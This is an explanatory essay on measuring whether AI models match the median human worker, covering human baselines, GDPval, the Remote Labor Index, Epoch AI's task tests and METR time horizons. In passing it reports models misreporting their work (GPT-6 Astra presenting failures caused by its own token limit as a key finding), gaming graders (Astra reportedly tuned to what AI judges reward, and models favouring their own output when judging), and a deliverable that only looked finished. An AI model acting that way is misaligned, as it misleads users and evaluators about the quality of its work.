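A model can also beat every median and still have a lower total than every worker. If each worker's 1 becomes a 5, the scores are (9, 5, 5), (5, 9, 5) and (5, 5, 9). The medians are still 5, and the model still beats every median, but each worker now totals 19 and the model totals 18. Beating the human median on every benchmark in a list therefore doesn't show that a model beats the median human overall, even if the list covers the entire job.

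Ranking people overall also requires deciding how much each task counts. In the original table, A overtakes the model by 33 points to 30 if invoices count three times as much as each of the other tasks. For a job, the obvious basis for these weights is how much time each task takes or how much damage a mistake does.

As the list of tasks grows, fewer workers beat the median on every one, so requiring this of an AI becomes a very strange standard. Google DeepMind lists ten faculties. If they were independent, a randomly chosen worker would have a (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of beating the median on all ten. Real abilities are correlated, so the true chance is higher. At a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it is 1 in 11.

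The 11 comes from a model in which each of a worker's ten scores is the sum of a general part, which is the same for all ten tasks, and a specific part, which is different for each. All eleven parts are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, so any two scores correlate at 0.5. The worker beats the median on a task if the two parts add up to more than zero, meaning that the specific part is bigger than minus the general part. This happens on all ten tasks only if minus the general part is smaller than all ten specific parts. Each of these eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

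By the same reasoning, about 1 person in 21 would beat the median on all of twenty tasks, compared with about 1 in a million if abilities were independent. Even if the correlation were 0.8, only about 23% of people would beat the median on all ten tasks. So finding one task on which a model is worse than the median person doesn't show that the model is below the median person overall, because the median person also scores below the median on several tasks. It is more useful to ask how badly the model fails and whether the job can be done without that task.

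Definitions of AGI often switch from comparing AI with a person to comparing it with human performance on each task. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* does this openly. It defines "full" AGI as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at the level of top experts, and says that no human has this kind of intelligence, only a large collection of experts combined. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, also argues for separating human-level AI from general intelligence, on the grounds that humans aren't general intelligences. A standard based on the median for each task is less demanding than either, but it still describes a composite that hardly any individual matches.

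People can make the same mistake with AI by counting the best system for each task as if they were all one system. Nobody could hire those systems as a single co-worker unless something joined them together. In a discussion of *2022 was the year AGI arrived*, a skeptic went through several AI advances and objected that a program that played the board game Diplomacy still worked in "a very limited domain".

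### What a human baseline should report

Someone who reads that a model "beats humans" usually can't check any of this, because the details are missing. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models. Only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined had a human baseline at all.

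A workable list of what to report exists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for describing tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, but its requirements for human baselines would suit bookkeeping just as well. Testers should state:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them
- how the people scored, and any differences between their test and the AI's
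- the conditions of the test, including which resources people could use
- if there was no human baseline, why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and what other reference point, such as expert judgment, readers can use instead

*STREAM (ChemBio)* also calls for a short justification if the human summary figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's. For example, a tester would need to justify comparing the model's average with the best person's score, but not comparing the model's best of ten attempts with people's average. In the second case, the tester should still list the extra attempts among the differences between the two tests.

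Developers were not meeting this standard in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports from that spring against the whole standard, not only the part on human baselines. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The paper's outlook is fairly hopeful, since each developer could improve a lot just by copying what another already does.

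To support a claim about the median worker, a study should also report its human participants' pay and experience. A baseline from "40 accountants" could mean 40 partners at large firms paid their usual rate, or 40 people who said they were accountants on a survey website and were paid $10. Tests that compare AI with freelancers or other professionals on paid work have a milder form of the same problem, because those professionals probably weren't chosen at random.

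### How many workers it takes

Suppose a tester draws 100 bookkeepers at random from the occupation, gives them and a model the same work, and the model outscores 60 of them. The best estimate is that the model would outscore 60% of all bookkeepers. But another random 100 would give a somewhat different number, so the tester should report a range. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives about 50% to 69% at the 95% level. (The method produces a range that contains the true figure in about 95% of repeated samples.)

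So 60 out of 100, which sounds like a comfortable win, only just supports the claim that the model is better than the median. A model exactly at the median would outscore 60 or more of 100 randomly chosen workers about 3% of the time. With smaller groups, the same 60% supports almost nothing:

| Workers outscored | 95% interval for the share of the occupation |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 15 of 25 | 41% to 77% |
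| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 240 of 400 | 55% to 65% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57% to 63% |

The top row has the same numbers as the forecasting contest, where the best bot outranked six of ten professionals. Even if those ten had been a random sample of professional forecasters, the bot could have been well below the profession's median or near its top.

The interval accounts for chance in which workers the tester sampled, but not in which assignments they were given. If all 100 bookkeepers did the same three assignments, and the model happened to be good at two of them, recruiting 900 more bookkeepers would narrow the interval without making the conclusion about bookkeeping any more reliable.

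The confidence interval also doesn't account for people who refused to take the test. Suppose the tester invited 200 bookkeepers, 100 accepted, and the model outscored 60 of them. The tester would report 60%. But suppose those who refused were mostly the busy ones with plenty of clients, and the model would have outscored only 40 of them. Then the true figure for all 200 is 50%, which puts the model exactly at the median. A larger sample with the same pattern of refusals would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be 60%.

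## Comparing finished pieces of work

The most direct way to compare a model with a worker is to give both the same assignment and have someone judge the results. Three evaluations have done this with work that people normally do for pay. Their results differ widely, but can all be correct because the evaluations used different work and defined success differently. In 2025, graders preferred GPT-5's work to an experienced professional's in 39% of comparisons on GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI. The same model did acceptable work on 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A year later, much stronger models failed every task that Epoch AI had drawn from its own work.

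### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). These are the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages within each sector. GPT-4o classified each occupation's tasks as digital or not, using the task lists in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, after weighting for importance, frequency and relevance.

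People from those occupations then wrote the assignments, based on their own past work. OpenAI required applicants to have at least four years of experience and a record of promotion and management responsibility, and to pass an interview and a quiz. It accepted fewer than 10% of them, and the average contributor had 14 years of experience. Each assignment consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished product. In manufacturing, for example, some assignments involved designing a new layout from detailed drawings to shorten walking distances. At least three reviewers checked each assignment. The full set has 1,320 assignments, and OpenAI published 220, five per occupation. The median published assignment takes a professional five hours.

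The main results are for those 220 assignments. A grader from the same occupation read the request and files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Blind grading keeps a grader's opinion of AI from affecting the verdict. Each model attempted each assignment three times and three people graded each attempt, so there were nine comparisons per model per assignment. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

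GDPval leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to other people, using proprietary software, handling personal data or relying on know-how that is hard to write down. It also leaves out the back-and-forth of normal work, since the request contains all the context and the model gets no chance to ask a question.

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best in the first results. Graders rated its work equal to or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude lost most often because it did not fully follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost most often because of bad formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. A prompt that told the model to look at its pages before submitting them eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

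OpenAI has an internal follow-up, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This improvement over an older model doesn't show how often either model beats a professional, and outsiders can't check an internal test.

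### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) bases its choice of work on a market instead of on GDP. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They ruled out 21 categories as unsuitable, advertised in the other 43, and bought samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The 358 freelancers they recruited had an average of 89 previous jobs and $23,364 in earnings on the site. The researchers narrowed 550 initial projects, plus some work found elsewhere online, to 240 projects in 23 categories. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest had cost more than $10,000. Many involve video, 3D models, graphic design, audio or architecture. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private.

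Trained evaluators look at the brief, the client's files, the professional's work and the AI's work, knowing which work is the AI's. They decide whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The AI's version is allowed small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. Three evaluators vote on each project, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

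The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's graders, but this doesn't show that their judgments were more reliable. Nearly every project failed in 2025, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on 95% of them. More reassuringly, the researchers personally checked every project that passed and found no wrongly rejected work in a random sample of 50. They expect agreement to fall as AI work improves.

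The index excludes projects that require physical labor, teamwork or contact with the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It excludes most legal work for privacy reasons. It also excludes content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. Leaving out writing makes sense for tracking progress, but it lowers the automation rate. Suppose a model passes 38 of 240 projects, or 16%. If the set also contained 60 writing projects and the model passed them all, its rate would be 98 out of 300, or 33%.

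| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, first published 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder reported that this figure covered 218 of the 240 projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now lists 15.8%. The November figure of 41.3% comes from Anthropic's own announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If the 41.3% covers all 240 projects, its 95% interval is roughly 35% to 48%, allowing for chance in which projects were included. The equivalent interval for Fable 5 is 12% to 21%, so the increase is far too large to be due to that chance.

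Some of the increase since 2025 comes from better conditions for the models. The first tests capped spending at $30 per project, and the computer-use sessions lasted an hour by default. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Under these conditions Fable 5 still scored nearly twice as much as Opus 4.8, at 8.3%, so the models themselves must have improved a lot. (Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run.)

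The failures have also changed. In 2025, one common failure was a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. By mid-2026, Fable 5 could redesign an engagement ring and produce a convincing picture of it, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for a professional job.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on jobs its staff do regularly. In the October 2026 round, described by Mantell and Stewart, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Unlike GDPval's assignments, these tasks require the model to find much of the context itself. Epoch graded the results with a rubric, a list of what it would expect from an employee's version. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

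*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce (the token budget), so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic using many examples of Epoch's style. It included so much information that the chart was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

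*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of a second round in November. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. The 17-point gap is striking because the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

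"None on any task" sounds more absolute than it is. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. If researchers remove tasks once models pass them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The test also covers only one small employer with unusual work. It is good evidence that current models can't replace Epoch's researchers, but weaker evidence about bookkeepers.

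### Why the results differ

The type of work probably matters most. GPT-5 did far better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index in the same year, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval concentrates on tasks many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. The few freelance projects that AI completed in 2025 were mostly in areas where models were already strong, including report writing, image generation, simple audio editing and interactive charts. Projects in architecture or game development require the model to operate visual software and notice when the result looks wrong.

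The length of the work is a less convincing explanation, even though the freelance projects take more than twice as long. Models' win rates fell steadily as assignments got longer on GDPval, but their success rate on the Remote Labor Index did not fall with length. Models needed only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music.

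The level of detail in the instructions also affects results. Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote GDPval's requests at 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Finding the right number in a spreadsheet is part of the job, and Epoch's tasks leave more of that work to the model. In a February 2026 Epoch report listed by Longterm Wiki, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham made the same criticism of this family of benchmarks, saying that the tasks were too self-contained to indicate full automation.

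Graders in GDPval choose the better piece of work, while graders in the other two tests decide whether the AI's work is good enough. Preference can be the harder standard, because a model can lose a comparison with work that any client would accept. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 29% of it as unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. They preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases, and found most of the rest acceptable but not as good as the professional's. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons and 29% of those losses were unfit for use, only about 18% of its work was clearly unusable. GPT-5 would probably have scored even higher on GDPval if graders had judged whether its work was acceptable, so the difference in standards can't explain why it scored so much higher there than on freelance projects.

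Conversely, if the professional and the model both do a poor job, the model can win the comparison with work that a client would send back.

### Why 65% of a rubric is still rejected work

Epoch scored the work at 65% by giving credit for each requirement a model met, but none of the same pieces of work passed, because a pass required meeting all of them. Hong and colleagues say that any of these results would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

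Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all ten is 0.65^10, or about 1.3%. At 82%, Fable 5.2's average, the chance would be about 14%. To meet all ten half the time, the model would need about a 93% chance on each. In practice, failures tend to occur together, so a model with a given average meets all ten requirements more often than these figures suggest.

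Requirements also differ in importance. An experiment can have working code, tidy data and a well-written report, but one wrong setting, such as Astra's token budget, can still invalidate its main conclusion. Someone has to notice the mistake before anyone relies on the report. The requirements that models already meet may also be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues therefore warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the job.

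Rejected work can still save time, though less than the speed of the models suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for an expert who tries the model once and redoes the assignment if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's own time

On the 220 published assignments, an expert working alone took 404 minutes on average and needed 109 minutes to review a model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of comparisons. If the expert reviews every piece and redoes the losing 61% from scratch, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. So a model 90 times as fast as the expert saves only 11% of the expert's time. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would have needed about an hour more than working alone. This estimate is too pessimistic because not every losing piece has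 to be redone from scratch, but it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

Readers also need to know whether a benchmark score is a pass rate or includes partial credit. Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional assignments with several steps, has both kinds of score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports pass rates of 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and 22.0% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, OpenAI used the partial-credit score to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, and put Astra 5.5 points ahead. The 59.3% reported for GPT-6 Astra in September was probably also a partial-credit score. If so, it doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra finished 59.3% of the assignments.

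The two scores in that comparison also cover different sets of tasks. Astra's covers all 122, but Fable 5.2's covers only 113, because the leaderboard dropped nine tasks on which a different model had replaced it. Similarly, Fable 5's safety filters had passed some tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8. If a model averages 60% on 113 tasks, its average over all 122 could be anywhere from 56% to 63%, depending on how it would have done on the missing nine. The missing tasks could therefore change the size of a 5.5-point lead considerably, but in this example they could not reverse it.

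### What a 50% win rate says about the median worker

A 50% win rate on GDPval does not show that a model equals the median worker, because each assignment has only one human result, from a professional whom OpenAI selected for a strong career. We would also need to know how often a second, ordinary professional would beat the first one.

As an invented example, suppose bookkeepers' abilities follow a bell curve, and luck affects the quality of each piece of work as much as ability does. The selected professional is one standard deviation above the average, at the 84th percentile. If a median bookkeeper did the same assignments, graders would prefer the median bookkeeper's work only about 24% of the time. A model as consistent as a person would therefore match the median with a 24% win rate, and a 50% win rate would put it at the 84th percentile. But if the selection favored people with impressive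 résumés who do ordinary work, a 50% win rate would only match the median. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without giving a random sample of bookkeepers the same test.

The Remote Labor Index also lacks a score for a second freelancer. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and the 100% it is compared with is the score of the original freelancers measured against their own work. A second freelancer would surely fail some of the projects, particularly as the first one could choose which past work to sell. Fable 5.2 would be well behind a second freelancer who passed 60%, but about level with one who passed 40%. The professionals in both tests also supplied the instructions, so they may have understood what was wanted better than someone reading those instructions for the first time.

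A 50% win rate also doesn't show how consistent the model's work is. A model could beat every bookkeeper in the country on half of its assignments and lose to all of them on the other half. Its win rate against any bookkeeper would be 50%, but its work would not be close to the median on any assignment. A comparison with only one human result per assignment can't distinguish this model from one that does average work every time, although the difference would matter a lot to an employer who gave it assignments all month.

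The way the test counts ties also affects the score. If a model and a professional are evenly matched and 10% of comparisons are ties, the model wins 45% and "wins or ties" 55%. GDPval's main measure is "wins or ties", so parity is somewhat above 50%. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% means graders preferred the professional's work outright in 52.4% of comparisons.

Disagreement among graders pulls win rates toward 50%. GDPval's graders agreed with one another about 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, that is the rate we would expect if each grader picked the better piece 82% of the time. A model that was better on 30% of assignments would then win about 37% of comparisons, and one that was better on 70% would win about 63%. The size of this effect varies by model, because graders agreed more about weak models, whose work was easier to tell from a person's.

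A high win rate on GDPval is good evidence that a model can produce professional-quality work on clearly described digital assignments. If the selected professionals are better than most, the win rate probably understates how well the model compares with the median worker. It also does not measure performance on the parts of the job that GDPval leaves out.

### Which work to test

SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, thinks GDPval was wrong to choose occupations by their sector's share of GDP. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about Agents' Last Exam in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They argue that AI affects some parts of the economy much more than others, that this unevenness will grow, and that many ordinary tasks already don't justify the price of a top model. They think the way to track the best models is to test them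 where they will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading, materials science and law, and deliberately omits government and real estate. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

This is a reasonable way to choose between expensive models, but a poor way to test whether one matches the median worker, because very few people design chips. A model that scores 19% on GDPx could still do most of an insurance clerk's work, and a model that scores 60% could be no better at that work. The scores are also low partly because safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment.

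Mazeika and colleagues have a different objection. They say O\*NET includes activities as general as "Retrieve information from electronic sources", so a benchmark can cover many of its activities without covering much actual work. They also think its occupations describe the continuing duties of long-term employees and don't fit freelance projects. That is a good reason to use Upwork's categories for the Remote Labor Index. But most workers are long-term employees, so a claim about the median worker has to cover those continuing duties.

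GDPval isn't representative of workers either. It selects occupations by total wages, leaves out the mostly physical ones, and gives each remaining occupation five published assignments, regardless of how many people it employs. Those 220 assignments involve 208 of the 1,470 tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count in O\*NET, or 14%. An average over 44 occupations also hides large differences. In the first results, the strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale work but did poorly in some other sectors. A claim about bookkeepers would be better tested with many bookkeeping assignments, chosen in proportion to how often bookkeepers get them.

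### Whether an AI can do the judging

Human judges are slow and expensive, so all these projects have a reason to automate the grading. OpenAI trained a grader, based on GPT-5, that agreed with human experts on GDPval about 66% of the time, while human experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Two judges choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the automatic grader had about three-quarters of the human experts' advantage over chance. It agreed with people least about the work of OpenAI's own strongest models, which fits other evidence that models tend to favor their own output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 assignments, some of which required internet access or programming languages it couldn't run.

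The Center for AI Safety tested a more elaborate judge, an agent that opened the files in real applications and inspected them as a client would. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it gave four earlier models the same combined score as human evaluators, about 3%. Then they applied it to two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

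The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing models with each other. But it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three, which makes it unsuitable for comparing them with people. Calibrating the judge on old models didn't help, since the newer ones made mistakes that were harder to see.

An AI judge tends to miss the same things that the AI worker got wrong. In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Catching this requires opening and examining the 3D file, which is the kind of computer work that models are still bad at.

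Training could make the problem worse. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it would help explain why Astra does so well on many benchmarks but trails Fable 5.2 by 17 points on Epoch's hand-graded tasks. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, and a model with that preference would be a poor judge of whether it has matched the median worker.

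## From single assignments to holding a job

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and most of Epoch AI's tests start with an assignment that somebody else has defined. Much of a bookkeeper's work doesn't start that way. A bookkeeper may have to take several easy steps that no brief lists: notice that a supplier has billed twice for the same delivery, remember how the owner settled a similar case last spring, ask the warehouse what arrived and hold back the payment.

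Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the difference in general terms. Tasks at work are often connected to one another, and many require dealing with other people. Sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree afterward about whether the result was good. Because a job lasts, an employee also has to learn how the firm does things, repair mistakes, and keep the work at an acceptable standard for months.

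### Twenty assignments in a row

A model that gets 95% of its assignments right has a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of getting twenty in a row right. How much this matters depends on how the assignments are connected. If they are twenty unrelated letters, the firm should expect about one bad letter, which it can probably tolerate. But if the model keeps the accounts for twenty months, each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance, so one undetected mistake makes every later month wrong.

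Review greatly reduces the share of assignments that end up wrong. Suppose 95% are right before review, and a colleague checks every assignment, catches 80% of the failures and gets those fixed. The share that are still wrong then falls from 5% to 1%.

| Success per assignment | Twenty in a row, no review | Twenty in a row, review catches 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 67% |
| 95% | 36% | 82% |
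| 98% | 67% | 92% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% |

People need the same allowance for errors. A bookkeeper who gets 99% of entries right and makes 1,000 entries a year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of a perfect year. Firms still employ bookkeepers, and they guard against mistakes by comparing the books with the bank statement and asking for a second signature on large payments. It would be unfair to demand a long run without errors from a model when almost no employee could manage one.

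But the usual checks may catch fewer of a model's mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but still need substantial correction. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the model's failures, the 82% in the table drops to 54%. Two workers with the same success rate can therefore be worth very different amounts to an employer.

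The table also assumes that failures are independent. A 5% failure rate is much less of a problem when the manager can predict which tasks the model will fail. If it fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, a manager who discovers this can give those to someone else and trust the model with the rest.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the best-known measure of how well models handle longer work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

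METR measures how long a task is by paying skilled professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates instead.

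Each agent gets six separate attempts at every task. METR then fits a logistic curve, which one can write like this:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

- t is the length of the task, in human time.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.
- k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as the forum writer tdko noted when the figures came out. These two numbers determine the curve, giving a k of about 0.8. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by about 43%, and GPT-5's predicted chance of success on an eight-hour task is 26%.

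If we extend the curve to shorter tasks, GPT-5 would reach 95%, the figure in the arithmetic above, only on those that take less than four minutes. This is an extrapolation, and METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. But it does show that a model with a "two-hour horizon" is far from reliable on two-hour assignments.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

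An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its odds can vary widely among tasks of that length. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This limits how much a second attempt can help. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts and a perfect checker would raise the success rate to 75%. With the pattern METR found, and even odds on the mixed third, they would raise it only to about 58%, and no number of attempts could raise it above about 67%.

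### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon falls from 12 hours at 50% to 70 minutes at 80%. To see whether that is a large drop, suppose an agent had the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its chance of getting through a task would then shrink exponentially with length, and the ratio of the two horizons would be

ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.32

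So an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success should have a horizon of about 3.9 hours at 80% success, a ratio of about 0.32. Astra's reported 80% horizon is 70 minutes, only 0.10 of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's ratio was 0.18, also well below 0.32.

Astra therefore fails at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. One possible reason is that it can't do some tasks, however short they are. If Astra could never do 16% of tasks and failed at a constant rate on the others, a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would imply an 80% horizon of about 68 minutes, almost exactly the reported figure. Astra's main problem would then be the tasks it can't do, more than a tendency to fail partway through long jobs. That would suit an employer who could identify those tasks.

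But errors in the human times would produce a similar drop. If METR's two fastest testers happened to get a task that takes most experts a day, METR would count the task as short, and an agent that failed it would seem to have failed an easy task.

People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer, so some of the drop may not be specific to AI. A writer in the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares how steeply the two success rates fall and finds that models had more or less caught up with METR's human testers by Claude 4.5. If a model's success falls no faster than people's, the two curves may cross only at an absurd length (the title's figure is about 845,000 years), or never. Nobody should take such a number literally, but unlike a fixed 50% or 80% standard, the comparison gives people and models the same allowance for failure.

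### The newest horizons

"12 hours" is misleadingly precise. Claude Opus 4.6 also had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but Lee points out that METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. METR now warns on its page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the others. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one mistake in how it fitted the curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

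The human side of the measurement is just as uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with failed human attempts included, which METR leaves out of its averages. A task that half of people fail is harder than the successful times suggest, and counting the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether any has reached a particular human level.

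METR's latest update, published on November 20, 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evidence. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

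The newer estimate of a work week is more than three times the 12 hours reported in September, and it is probably more accurate because the older tasks were too short to measure a model this strong. The 70-minute figure also looks doubtful, because the Mythos preview reached three hours at 80% in May. As of December 2026, the best public models seem to complete about half of well-defined software tasks that would take a skilled newcomer several days, and to be reliable only on much shorter ones.

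Models did worse on open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on code by running the code and rewarding what works, but rewarding a good choice of what to work on is much harder.

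METR found something similar when it compared costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* describes an experiment using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labor for each 1% gain in speed, and most of their time went into ideas that failed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, whereas people would have gained about 4% for the same money. The best agents were better value than people at small budgets, but no agent was better value beyond about $3,300. These models were older than Astra, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

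### What a week-long horizon leaves out

METR itself explains why even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. The human testers are like new hires or outside contractors, who lack the background of an experienced employee. Nearly all the tasks are technical, and they are "cleaner" than real work, which often involves other people and has no automatic score.

Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*, citing METR's original paper, that hardly any of the tasks limit the agent's resources, none involves another agent, and very few punish a single mistake. A programmer whose code fails a test can fix it and run the test again, but a bookkeeper who pays the wrong company may not get the money back.

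Witkin concludes that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, because figures from real work inside OpenAI show the same pattern at a lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often its agents completed the tasks that its researchers gave them without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
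|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

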